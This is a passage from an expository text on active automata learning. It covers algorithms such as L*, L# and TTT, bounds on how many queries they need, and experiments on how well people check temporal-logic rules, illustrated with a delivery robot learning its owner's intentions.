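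In the delivery example, the root of the tree holds the empty continuation. Its "yes" branch ends at the state empty-handed, and its "no" branch leads to the continuation *d*, which separates carrying ("yes") from spoiled ("no"). The learner never asks about *dd*, *od* or *pdd*, so it asks about 14 histories instead of 17. When it receives a counterexample, it splits one leaf into two and labels the new branching point with the continuation found by Rivest and Schapire's search.

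In larger automata, the saving depends on the shape of the tree. With 20 states and three events, there are 60 transitions. Sifting takes at most five questions per transition if the tree is balanced, or 300 in total, but it can take 19 per transition if the tree is a single long chain, or 1,140. The learner has little control over the shape because the continuations come from the teacher's counterexamples, so the worst-case number of questions still grows as *kn*².

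### L# and apartness

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduces L#, which keeps all the answers in an observation tree instead of a table or a discrimination tree. The root is the empty history, each event leads to a new node, and every history that the person has judged is a path from the root. Two nodes are apart if the tree already contains different verdicts on the same continuation from both.

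Apartness is a proof that two histories lead to different states, and further answers cannot overturn it. The learner maintains a basis of nodes that are all apart from one another, so each is certainly a separate state. The frontier consists of the one-event extensions of basis nodes that are not themselves in the basis. The learner then applies four rules:

- If a frontier node is apart from every basis node, it is a new state, and the learner moves it into the basis.
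- If the learner has not yet tried some event from a basis node, it asks about the extended history. This adds a node to the frontier.
- If a frontier node could still be the same state as either of two basis nodes, the learner takes a continuation that separates those two and tries it on the frontier node. Whatever the answer, it must differ from the verdict for at least one of them.
- If no other rule applies, the learner merges each frontier node with the one basis node that it could still match. It checks the resulting hypothesis against the tree and, if they agree, makes an equivalence query.

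Vaandrager and colleagues designed L# for Mealy machines, automata that give an output after every event instead of one verdict at the end. Sanders (2024) adapted it in *The Lsharp Algorithm for Deterministic Finite Automata* to teachers who answer only yes or no. With such teachers, the tree can contain nodes whose verdict the learner doesn't know.

In the delivery example, L# asks the same first seven questions as L\* and proposes the same wrong hypothesis. When *ppd* enters the tree, *pp* becomes apart from *p*, because *pd* is acceptable and *ppd* is not. *pp* was already apart from the empty history, so it joins the basis without another question. The learner then asks about *ppp* and *ppo*, and tries *d* on the four frontier nodes that could be either carrying or spoiled. The total is again 14 histories, including one from the teacher.

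Vaandrager and colleagues also describe an adaptive version of L#, in which the next event of a history depends on the outputs so far. A person could answer such questions by watching a history unfold and saying after each event whether stopping there would be acceptable. Sanders tested adaptive versions on random automata with 60 states and between 2 and 100 events. They consistently needed fewer membership queries than L\* with Rivest and Schapire's search, Kearns and Vazirani's algorithm, and TTT, a later algorithm based on discrimination trees. Part of the advantage came from the teacher giving them more information per query. Without adaptive questions, L# performed about as well as the tree-based learners.

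### The upper bound

According to *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager), the most efficient learners all need O(*kn*² + *n* log *m*) membership queries and make at most *n* − 1 failed equivalence queries. TTT, L# and Rivest and Schapire's version of L\* all meet this bound.

The *kn*² term comes from the *kn* transitions, since finding where each one leads can take a separate question for nearly every state. The *n* log *m* term comes from the counterexamples. There are at most *n* − 1 of them, and searching each one takes about log₂ *m* questions.

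The O hides constant factors, but the table version of L\* gives definite numbers. It needs at most *kn*² + *n* questions for the table and, when *m* = 100, at most seven for each counterexample:

| States (*n*) | Events (*k*) | Table entries | Searching counterexamples | Maximum membership queries | Maximum equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 310 | 63 | 373 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 63 | 1,073 | 10 |
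| 20 | 3 | 1,220 | 133 | 1,353 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 4,020 | 133 | 4,153 | 20 |

Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the total number of questions. The length of the counterexamples matters much less. If each had a million events instead of 100, learning the ten-state automaton would take at most 117 more questions.

The size of the alphabet can matter more than the number of states. The office robot's Coffee task needs only three states, but with an alphabet of 256 letters, the table can have up to 2,307 entries. With only the four letters relevant to the task, the maximum would be 39.

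The bound is less useful for ten chores in any order, which need 1,024 states. The table then has 10,241 rows. It needs at least ten columns to distinguish 1,024 states with yes-or-no entries, so it has at least 102,410 entries. The learner who knew that the person required some subset of the chores needed only ten questions.

Learners often need far fewer questions than the bound allows. Vaandrager and colleagues tested L# on models of bank cards and of the SSH, TCP and TLS network protocols, with up to 66 states. It needed between *kn* and 4*kn* queries, or one to four per transition on average. For 20 states and three events, that would be 60 to 240 questions instead of more than a thousand. But these models were Mealy machines, which give an output after every event, so a person who answers only yes or no would probably face more questions.

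### Counting events as well as questions

Because longer histories take longer to judge, researchers also measure symbol complexity, the total number of events in all the histories the learner asks about. For software, the usual reason is that a test's running time is proportional to its length.

The 17 histories in the delivery table contain 40 events. If the owner had returned *ppd* followed by twenty *o*'s, Rivest and Schapire's search would have produced the continuation *d* followed by twenty *o*'s. This continuation separates carrying from spoiled as well as *d* does, but it makes every history in its column 21 events longer than the beginning of the row. Including the search, the learner would use 22 histories with 276 events, which is less than a third more histories but almost seven times as many events.

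*The TTT Algorithm* (Isberner, Howar and Steffen, 2014) introduces TTT, which reduces this overhead. TTT treats a continuation from a counterexample as temporary and, when it can, replaces it with a single event followed by a continuation that is already in the discrimination tree. In the example, a delivery leads from carrying to empty-handed and from spoiled to spoiled, and the empty continuation already separates those two states. TTT can therefore replace the 21-event continuation with *d*. Frohme, Howar and Steffen (2025) choose TTT in *LearnLib* for counterexamples that come from monitoring a running system, where an error may appear only after days of operation.

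L# can also end up with long continuations. Vaandrager and colleagues give its symbol complexity as O(*kmn*² + *nm* log *m*), which is the bound on queries multiplied by *m*, assuming that *m* is at least roughly as large as *n*. A history has a beginning of fewer than *n* events, possibly one more event, and a continuation that can be nearly as long as the counterexample it came from. In the table version with *n* = 10, *k* = 3 and *m* = 100, 373 histories of up to 109 events contain at most 40,657 events. At one second per event, that maximum would take a person more than eleven hours. With 20 states the maximum is 161,007 events, or nearly 45 hours. Kruger's *How to handle long counterexamples* describes a variant of L# that used 20.5% fewer events where long separating continuations were common.

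A low query count can be misleading. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager mention an algorithm from 2020 that learns certain automata with one membership-type query and a few equivalence queries. The membership-type query is very long, so counting it as one query does not reflect how much the teacher has to judge.

### Learners published in 2025 and 2026

Recent learners have not improved the general bound. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) still treats L# as the state of the art and describes it as competitive with TTT. *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2025) reached a bound of the same order for one class of automata that accept or reject infinite histories.

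Recent work reduces the number of queries by using prior knowledge or more informative answers. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* uses AL#, an adaptive learner that starts from reference models that may resemble the target. If a robot's owner wants nearly the same thing as the previous owner, such a learner could first try the separating continuations from the previous owner's model. In *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, the learner can use prior knowledge to answer some of its own queries.

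More informative answers can help a learner greatly when some mistakes are irreparable. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) includes a version of L# for systems in which errors persist once they occur. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) uses a related kind of question, whose answer also shows whether a rejected history could still become acceptable.

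The delivery robot's owner could give this information by answering "not yet" for *p* and "ruined" for *pp*. The learner would then identify the spoiled state as soon as it asked about *pp*, and would not need to ask about any continuation of a ruined history. It could build the correct three-state hypothesis from the first seven membership queries, and the owner would accept that hypothesis at the first equivalence query.

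## The fewest questions any learner can get by with

With 20 states and three events, L\* may need more than a thousand questions. A lower bound is a number of questions that no possible learner can beat. To prove one, researchers usually imagine a teacher, called the adversary, who has not yet settled on an intention. The adversary gives whichever answers leave the most candidate intentions open, and at the end picks any candidate that fits them all. An honest teacher with that intention in mind could have given the same answers, so a learner that stops while two candidates remain risks being wrong.

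### Counting the candidates

In the worst case, a yes-or-no answer leaves at least half of the candidate intentions possible, so a learner needs at least log₂ *N* answers to identify one of the *N* different intentions that automata with *n* states can express.

Counting the ways to build the automaton gives an upper estimate. Each of the *n* states has *k* transitions, and each transition can lead to any of *n* states, which gives *n*^(*kn*) possibilities. There are 2^*n* ways to choose the accepting states. The (*n* − 1)! ways of renaming the states other than the start state don't change the language, so the total is at most *n*^(*kn*) · 2^*n* / (*n* − 1)!. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) uses this count for alphabets of two events.

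A simple example gives a lower bound. A board has *n* squares in a row, with a token on the first. One event, a "step", moves the token to the next square, or leaves it in place if it is on the last. Each of the other *k* − 1 events sends the token from each square to a fixed destination that the learner doesn't know. A history is acceptable if the token ends on the last square. Each square is a separate state because each is a different number of steps from the last square. There are *n*^((*k*−1)*n*) ways to choose the destinations, and each gives a different set of acceptable histories. A learner therefore needs at least (*k* − 1)*n* log₂ *n* yes-or-no answers.

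With ten states and three events, this comes to at least 67 answers, and the upper estimate of log₂ *N* is 91. For the delivery robot's three states and three events, *N* is between 729 and 78,732. Even a learner who knew that three states were enough would therefore need at least ten answers in the worst case. L\* asked 16 questions and also received a counterexample.

On the board, a learner can come close to the counting bound. To find out where an event sends the token from the fourth square, it asks about a history made up of three steps, that event, and then some further steps. The answer shows whether the destination is within that many further steps of the end, so the learner can halve the range of possible destinations with each question. With eight squares and three events, there are 16 unknown destinations, and finding each takes three questions, for a total of 48, which is exactly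 log₂ of the number of boards.

### One secret sequence

Often no available question splits the candidates evenly. Suppose the owner accepts exactly one history, a secret code of *L* presses on two buttons. Angluin pointed out in 1988 that a DFA with *L* + 2 states can recognise the code. The DFA has one state for each number of correct presses from 0 to *L*, and one for histories that can no longer match the code. The adversary answers "no" to every membership query, and each answer eliminates at most one code. The learner therefore needs 2^*L* − 1 questions in the worst case, although log₂ of the number of codes is only *L*.

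A code of ten presses can take 1,023 questions to find, or nearly three hours at ten seconds per question. A code of 20 presses can take 1,048,575 questions, or about 121 days. Guessing in random order still takes about half as many questions on average. In *The query complexity of learning DFA*, Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues (1994) extended a lower bound on membership queries to learners that make random choices.

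The same argument applies to an owner who accepts every history except one. The learner could get a thousand "yes" answers without finding the exception. A learner that uses only membership queries therefore cannot find a rare objection efficiently unless it has some idea of which histories to ask about.

A single equivalence query reveals the code if the learner may propose an automaton that accepts nothing, because the only possible counterexample is then the code itself. If every hypothesis had to name one specific code, the teacher could return that code as the counterexample and so rule out nothing else.

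### Proposing rules without asking about cases

Equivalence queries alone can be enough if the learner may propose any set of histories. In the majority-vote strategy that Angluin describes, the hypothesis accepts a history if more than half of the remaining candidates accept it. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of them. For ten states and three events, 91 such queries would be enough. However, the hypothesis may not correspond to any automaton of manageable size, and the teacher would have to check how it classifies every history.

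Angluin (1990) proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no learner can identify every DFA from equivalence queries alone if both the number of queries and the size of the hypotheses must be polynomial.

The proof uses histories of zeros and ones divided into *r* blocks, each with two halves of *r* digits. The owner has one position in mind for each block. A history is acceptable if, in every block, the digit at that position is the same in both halves. There are *r*^*r* candidates, since the owner can choose any of *r* positions in each block. Each candidate needs just 3*r*² + 2 states, because a judge has to remember only one digit at a time.

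The adversary has a reply to every hypothesis of moderate size:

- If the hypothesis rejects some history in which the two halves of every block are identical, the adversary returns that history. Every candidate accepts it, so the learner eliminates none of them.
- If the hypothesis accepts all such histories, it must also accept one in which the halves of every block differ in more than a quarter of their positions. The automaton has too few states to remember a whole half, so two very different first halves *x* and *y* lead to the same state. It then treats *y* followed by *x* just as it treats *x* followed by *x*. The adversary returns this history as unacceptable, which eliminates only the candidates that accept it. These are the ones whose chosen position happens to match in every block, a fraction of at most (3/4)^*r*.

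With *r* = 100, each candidate has 30,002 states, and the adversary can answer any hypothesis with up to three million states in this way. Each answer eliminates at most about one candidate in three trillion, so the learner needs about three trillion hypotheses. Majority vote would need at most 664 hypotheses, but they would be far larger automata.

### Lower bounds when both questions are available

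L\* avoids both problems by combining the two kinds of question. Kruger and colleagues proved a lower bound for every learner that does so. If *M* is the number of membership queries and *E* the number of failed equivalence queries, then in the worst case, for *n* ≥ 3 and *k* ≥ 2,

*M* + (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1) · *E* ≥ (*k* − 1) · ⌊*n*/2⌋ · (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1).

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ and ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding up and down. Kruger and colleagues state the result for Mealy machines and say it is straightforward to adapt to DFAs.

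The machines in the proof resemble the board, except that the learner's only signal is a bell that rings when a particular event, *b*, happens while the token is on the second-last square. From each square in the first half of the board, every event other than a step, including *b*, sends the token to an unknown square in the second half. From the second half, these events send it to the last square, where it stays.

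To test whether an event leads to a certain square, the learner has to follow the event with exactly as many steps as separate that square from the second-last one, and then *b*. If the guess is wrong, the bell does not ring and the learner rules out only one destination, so it cannot halve the range as before. Each destination can be any of ⌈*n*/2⌉ squares, so finding it can take ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 questions. There are (*k* − 1)⌊*n*/2⌋ destinations to find. A counterexample reveals at most one of them, because the token jumps from the first half to the second only once in any history. One failed hypothesis can therefore save at most ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1 membership queries, which is why *E* has that weight in the formula.

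The table gives the bound for three sizes and how long a person would take to answer if the learner used only membership queries and each took ten seconds. It also shows how many membership queries are still needed if *n* − 1 hypotheses fail, and the maximum for the table version of L\* with counterexamples of length 100.

| States (*n*) | Events (*k*) | Lower bound | Time at ten seconds each | Membership queries still needed after *n* − 1 failed hypotheses | Maximum for L\* |
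|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 80 | 13 minutes | 44 | 573 |
| 10 | 32 | 620 | 1 hour 43 minutes | 584 | 3,273 |
| 20 | 32 | 2,790 | 7 hours 45 minutes | 2,619 | 12,953 |

Ten seconds is plausible for these machines because the test histories have fewer than *n* events. Checking whole hypotheses would take additional time.

For large *n* and *k*, the lower bound is about *kn*²/4, and the main term of the upper bound is *kn*². No future learner can therefore reduce the worst case by much more than a factor of four, unless it makes many more equivalence queries. *Algorithms for learning finite automata from queries* (Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues, 1997) gave an earlier lower bound of (*k* − 1)*n*²/16, also for a weighted sum of the two kinds of query, which is 775 for 20 states and 32 events.

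For learners that use only membership queries, counting gives a higher lower bound than the formula when the automaton is small. With ten states and 32 events, the lower bound is 1,030 answers from counting and 620 from the formula. At 20 states, the formula gives the higher bound, 2,790 compared with 2,680.

### Trading whole-rule checks for more cases

Equivalence queries are harder for a person to answer than membership queries, so a learner might want to make fewer of them. Balcázar and colleagues showed in 1994 that a learner can do this by asking more membership queries. *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Learning DFA* (Balcázar, Díaz and colleagues, 1996) gave a version that runs on many processors at once.

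Before proposing a hypothesis, this learner extends every row and column of its table by all sequences of up to about log₂ *n* events. If the longer sequences reveal no new state and the hypothesis is still wrong, the correct automaton has at least log₂ *n* more states than the hypothesis. The learner therefore finds about log₂ *n* missing states after each failed hypothesis instead of one, which reduces the number of equivalence queries from about *n* to the order of *n*/log *n*.

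For 20 states, this means at most nine equivalence queries instead of 20. But with three possible events, the first round alone covers all 265,720 histories of up to eleven events. That may be acceptable for software that answers thousands of queries per second, but not for a person.

The number of equivalence queries cannot fall much further. Balcázar and colleagues proved that any polynomial-time learner needs at least on the order of *n*/log *n* of them in the worst case. They describe getting counterexamples as inherently sequential, because even a learner that can ask many questions at once must wait for one counterexample before it can make good use of the next.

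### The worst case for L#

Kruger and colleagues also found machines that force L# close to its upper bound. In one family, with at least as many events as states, each state except the first has its own event that produces a distinctive output only in that state. To identify a state, L# tries only the events that have already separated the states it knows. It never tries the event that would reveal the next state, so it needs *n* − 1 counterexamples, even when the teacher always returns the shortest one.

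A second family tests whether the length of counterexamples matters. Here one event never changes the state, and the teacher pads each counterexample with many repetitions of it. L# searches the counterexample by halving, but cuts within the padding give it no useful information, so it has to keep halving until it has removed most of the padding. For *k* ≥ *n* + 1, the number of membership queries is at least

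(*k* − 3) · *n* · (*n* − 1) + (*n* − 1) · log₂(*m*/*n* − 1).

With 20 states, 32 events and counterexamples of length 100, this comes to 11,058 queries, or almost 31 hours at ten seconds each. The padding accounts for only 38 of them. Most of the rest come from transitions that lead back to the start state, because L# can identify that destination only by ruling out every other state.

This result shows that the *n* log *m* term in L#'s bound cannot be removed, but it does not show that every learner needs such a term. In the machines used to prove the general lower bound, the token never returns to an earlier square, so the useful part of a counterexample is always short.

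### Littlestone dimension and consistency dimension

In the published version of *Bounds in query learning*, Chase and Freitag (2020) describe a learner whose number of queries does not depend on *m*. They start from two measures of how hard a class of candidates is to learn.

The Littlestone dimension, *d*, is the depth of the deepest binary tree of questions for which every pattern of answers fits some candidate. For the first board with eight squares and three events, *d* = 48, because the owner could answer each of the 48 questions either way. Since *d* is at most log₂ *N*, it grows no faster than the order of *n* log *n* for *n*-state DFAs over two events.

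A learner that may propose any set of histories needs exactly *d* + 1 equivalence queries in the worst case. For each history, it predicts whichever verdict, "yes" or "no", would leave the group of candidates with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension *d*, since they could then form a tree of depth *d* + 1. Any counterexample to the predictions therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. Peter Auer and Philip Long proved in 1994 that adding membership queries can reduce the total by at most a constant factor.

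The consistency dimension, *c*, deals with predictions that the learner isn't allowed to propose. It is the smallest number such that, for any set of histories outside the allowed hypotheses, some *c* of the set's verdicts are enough to show that none of those hypotheses matches it. For *n*-state DFAs, *c* is at most *n*(*n* + 1). A set that needs more than *n* states has at least *n* + 1 beginnings in different Myhill–Nerode classes. These form *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a separating sequence, which gives two verdicts.

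Chase and Freitag's learner combines the two ideas:

1. If the dimension would fall whichever answer the person gave about some history, the learner asks about that history.
2. Otherwise, it works out its predictions for all histories. If an *n*-state DFA matches them, it makes an equivalence query.
3. If no such DFA exists, some *c* of the predictions cannot all be right. The learner asks about *c* − 1 of these. Either one of the answers contradicts a prediction, or the remaining prediction must be wrong. In both cases the dimension falls.

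The total is at most (*c* − 1)*d* + 1 queries when *c* is at least two. For DFAs over two events, this gives O(*n* log *n*) equivalence queries and O(*n*³ log *n*) membership queries, however long the counterexamples are.

The independence from *m* has little practical value. For ten states and three events, with *c* at most 110 and *d* at most 91, Chase and Freitag's learner needs up to 9,920 queries. The table version of L\* needs at most 373 membership queries when counterexamples have 100 events, and would need more than 9,920 only if counterexamples had more than 2^1,067 events. To choose its questions, Chase and Freitag's learner also has to compute the Littlestone dimension of enormous sets of automata, and their bound doesn't include the time this takes.

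The two dimensions are more useful for telling which classes of intentions are learnable at all. Chase and Freitag proved that polynomially many queries are enough for a family of classes if and only if both dimensions grow polynomially. The secret code example shows why both matter. Its Littlestone dimension is only one, because a single "yes" identifies the code. But if every hypothesis must name a specific code, the consistency dimension is 2^*L*, since the learner can rule out "accepts nothing" only by checking every code. Allowing "accepts nothing" as a hypothesis removes this difficulty.

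### Questions that remain open

One of the open problems Kruger and colleagues listed in 2023 is to find an efficient learner whose number of queries does not depend on the length of counterexamples. Chase and Freitag's learner has this property, but for counterexamples of any realistic length it needs many more queries than length-dependent learners.

Another question is whether adaptive questions, which help in experiments, can also improve the order of growth in the worst case. There was also no nontrivial lower bound on symbol complexity. Such a bound could matter more than any of the bounds on the number of questions when a person has to read each history.

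### What "worst case" means for a particular intention

These lower bounds apply to a class of intentions, such as all those an *n*-state automaton can express, not to any single intention. For any given intention, some learner happens to propose the correct automaton first and needs only one equivalence query. A lower bound guarantees only that every learner, including this one, needs at least the stated number of queries on some intention in the class.

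The counting bound goes further, because it holds for nearly all members of the class. A learner that asks at most *q* yes-or-no questions can receive only 2^*q* patterns of answers, so it can identify at most 2^*q* intentions. Therefore, at most about one candidate in a thousand can be identified with log₂ *N* − 10 questions or fewer.

But almost no automata resemble anything a person would want. If every transition is chosen at random, each event has a different, arbitrary effect in every state. The bell machines are just as artificial. In ordinary intentions, most events change nothing in most states, and many violations lead to the same spoiled state.

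Models of real systems also tend to be easier than the worst case. Kruger and colleagues examined 46 models of network protocols and bank cards. In 23 of them, one event was enough to separate any two states, and in more than two thirds, two events were enough. On the bell machines, by contrast, a separating sequence can be nearly as long as the board.

A learner does not need equivalence queries if it knows that *h* events are always enough to separate two states. Kruger and colleagues describe a version of L# that tries every sequence of *h* + 1 events from each state it finds, which takes at most *nk*^(*h*+1) queries. For ten states and three events, that is 90 queries if *h* = 1 and 270 if *h* = 2. If *h* events are not always enough, the learner may stop with the wrong automaton and have no way to detect the error.

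Prior knowledge of the intention's form can help even more. In the example of the ten chores, ten questions can replace learning 1,024 states. For short instructions, the general bounds are already low. With four states and four events, Kruger and colleagues' formula gives six queries, and a counting argument gives 24 if the learner uses only membership queries.

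## Whether people can check a whole hypothesis, and what can replace the check

L\* stops only when someone confirms that its hypothesis is right about every history. The owner of the delivery robot would have to look at an automaton or a formula and notice that it allows a second pickup. Several research groups have tested how well people check rules of this kind, and people did poorly.

### Experiments on checking rules

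In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary opponents. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTLf that adds measurements and time limits, for example "stay left of column five for the first ten steps". For each rule and map, participants said whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. Each participant answered 30 questions and earned money for correct answers.

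The participants were right 45% of the time on average, while random guessing among three answers would give 33%. Someone who knew one answer in six and guessed the rest would do about as well. Siu told MIT News that performance was "quite terrible". Whether the rules appeared as formulas, English text or decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy.

Participants also tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, so they were right more often than not about valid rules but wrong more often than not about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This bias is especially harmful to a learner like L\*, which stops as soon as the teacher approves a hypothesis. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems,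 scored somewhat higher. But the 13 who knew these methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether working through examples would help. The 55 participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw three paths that obeyed the rule and won before calling it valid, or one path that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that the paths obeyed the rule.

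| Group | Accuracy (chance is 50%) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew no paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no software check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths took about twice as long but did not significantly change accuracy. A rule is invalid if even one path loses, so three winning paths do not show that it is valid. When a rule was invalid, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it, so they had understood the rule well enough to follow it. One participant described the better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

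In the group without the software check, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. In an equivalence query, such a path could be a false counterexample. A simple solution is to have software check whether the hypothesis accepts a history, so that the person only has to judge the history itself.

These tasks were easier than an equivalence query in one respect. Participants only had to check that everything the rule allowed was acceptable, which Angluin calls a subset query. An equivalence query also requires checking that the rule allows everything acceptable. On the other hand, participants checked the rules against an unfamiliar game instead of their own wishes, and the formulas were fairly long, at 17 to 97 symbols.

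If people had a 65% chance of catching each wrong hypothesis, a learner that proposed nine wrong hypotheses would have all nine corrected only about 2% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since early hypotheses may contain errors that almost anyone would notice. People are most likely to miss hypotheses that are wrong only about unusual histories.

### Reading a rule, writing one and judging one history

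People have difficulty checking a hypothesis partly because they misread the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave questions about LTL to students on a logic course and to 29 researchers who had used LTL before. In one survey, 57 students got 23% of translations from LTL into English wrong, while the researchers got 15% wrong. Both groups made more errors translating English into LTL, where the students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%.

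One common mistake was to think that *a* **U** *b* allows *b* never to happen. An owner who made this mistake would think that the correct formula for the delivery robot, **G**(*p* → **X**(¬*p* **U** *d*)), accepts *po*, in which the robot still holds the item at the end. The owner might therefore reject a correct hypothesis.

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later compared three tasks in five surveys: judging whether one history satisfies a formula, describing a formula in English, and writing a formula. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

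| Respondents | Judging one history | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course that taught LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at or connected with a symposium on LTLf | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students new to LTL, before a lecture on it | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

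The questions differed between surveys, so the rows are not directly comparable, but judging a single history was the easiest of the three tasks in every group. This is encouraging for learners that rely on membership queries, especially as respondents had to read a formula to judge a history. People who judge histories against their own wishes do not need to read a formula, although they can make other kinds of mistake.

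More recent work has tried to make rules easier to understand. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface to build LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour. They generally understood the results, but some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and the end, even in a question whose answer depended only on the constraint. *pd* and *ppd* also differ in what happens between the start and the end. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models add a short explanation to each formula they write, and also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. The explanations may not help people check formulas, because translating rules into English did not make participants more accurate in the study by Siu and colleagues.

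In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well formal specifications captured what a program was meant to do, and they rated machine-written specifications about the same as the reference ones. These ratings measure how good a specification looks to a reader, and participants in the study by Siu and colleagues tended to approve rules that were wrong. Another option is to train people. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutoring system built around the known mistakes. That could help engineers, but few robot owners are likely to take a course in temporal logic.

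### Random histories

In 1988, Angluin suggested a practical substitute for equivalence queries when experts cannot answer them reliably. The learner draws histories at random and asks the expert to judge each one. Any history on which the expert's verdict differs from the hypothesis is a counterexample, and if all the verdicts agree, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

The number of histories depends on two choices. The first, ε, is the error rate that the learner is willing to tolerate, measured as the proportion of random histories that the hypothesis misjudges. The second, δ, is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse hypothesis than that. For its *i*-th check, the learner needs

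*q*ᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)⌉

histories. To see why, suppose that the hypothesis misjudges more than a fraction ε of histories. Each random history then has a probability of less than 1 − ε of agreeing with it, so the probability that all *q* agree is less than (1 − ε)^*q*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*q*). The formula makes this at most δ/2^*i*. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to one, the total risk over all the checks is at most δ.

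With a tolerated error of 1% and 95% confidence, the first check needs 369 histories. The table shows how this number changes with the tolerated error:

| Tolerated error | Histories for the first check | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 | 12 minutes |
| 1% | 369 | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 3,689 | 10 hours |
| 0.01% | 36,889 | 102 hours |

Later checks need more histories, up to 993 for the tenth. Ten complete checks at 1% would take 6,813 histories, or almost 19 hours. The actual number would usually be lower, because the learner can stop a check at the first disagreement.

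The guarantee does little to rule out errors on rare histories. Suppose the robot's hypothesis still allows a second pickup, and only one random history in 10,000 contains this mistake and no other violation. The hypothesis then easily meets the 1% standard, and it has a 96% chance of passing a check with 369 histories.

Angluin's own example is more extreme. The learner has to find a secret code, and the number of random examples it needs to meet the standard grows only in proportion to the code's length. The learner outputs the code if it is among the examples, and otherwise outputs any other code it has not seen. That wrong answer still counts as approximately correct because both codes rarely come up in random sampling.

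Roy and Huang tested random checks on hypotheses they knew to be wrong, taken from runs of their learner that had stopped too early. When events could occur in any order, 60 random histories exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses. In four simulated environments, where histories had to be physically possible, 60 random histories exposed only 3 of 135 wrong hypotheses, and 300 exposed 21. The remaining hypotheses misjudged at most 0.2% of random histories, so they would easily have met a 1% error standard.

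A low error rate on random histories is also weak evidence of what a robot will do once it plans with the hypothesis. If carrying two items at once saves time and the hypothesis allows it, the robot may do so on every trip, however rare this was in the sample. The random histories would cover such cases only if they came from a robot already planning with the hypothesis.

### Conformance testing

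Engineers who learn models of software face a similar problem, because a running program cannot answer an equivalence query. They often use conformance testing, which generates a suite of test histories from the hypothesis. Kruger and colleagues call a suite *t*-complete if it exposes every wrong hypothesis, as long as the correct automaton has at most *t* more states than the hypothesis.

In one standard construction, the tester takes a history that leads to each state of the hypothesis and extends each history with every sequence of up to *t* + 1 events. The tester then adds continuations that distinguish the hypothesis's states, to check that each extended history has led to the right state.

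L\*'s first hypothesis for the delivery robot has two states, one accepting and one rejecting, so the empty continuation separates them. For *t* = 0, the suite consists of the seven histories that the learner has already asked about. For *t* = 1, it has 22 histories, including *ppd*, which exposes the missing state. At most 15 extra questions therefore replace the first equivalence query, and the owner never needs to look at the hypothesis.

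Checking the correct three-state hypothesis with *t* = 1 takes 52 histories, including all those from earlier steps. The learner could therefore identify the intention with 52 membership queries and no equivalence queries if it knew that four states were enough. L\* used 16 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

The suites grow exponentially with *t*. For the two-state hypothesis, the suite has 67 histories when *t* = 2 and 202 when *t* = 3. It roughly triples each time *t* increases by one because there are three events. With ten states, ten events and *t* = 3, the suite has at least 101,111 histories. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost twelve days without a break to check them. Kruger and colleagues consider values of *t* above three infeasible in most cases, even for software. They also point out that assuming only a few states are missing is usually unrealistic.

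Even a simple requirement can involve more than three missing states. Suppose the owner allows the robot to sound its horn at most ten times a day. With only two events, "horn" and "anything else", the DFA needs twelve states. A learner that has received only "yes" answers would have a one-state hypothesis that accepts everything. A test suite that is certain to find the error must allow for eleven missing states, and under the standard construction it contains all 8,191 sequences of up to twelve events. A single question about eleven blasts would also reveal the limit, but the learner would need some reason to ask it.

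### Looking a fixed number of events ahead

The version of L# that needs no equivalence queries, which Kruger and colleagues call L#ₕ, relies instead on the assumption that *h* events are always enough to separate two different states. Any number of states may be missing.

L#ₕ tries every sequence of *h* + 1 events from each state. The first event leads to a neighbouring state, and the other *h* identify that state. If the neighbour gives the same results as a known state on every sequence of *h* events, they are the same state, because otherwise one of these sequences would have separated them. If it differs from every known state, it is new, and the learner explores from there. When no new states appear, the automaton is complete.

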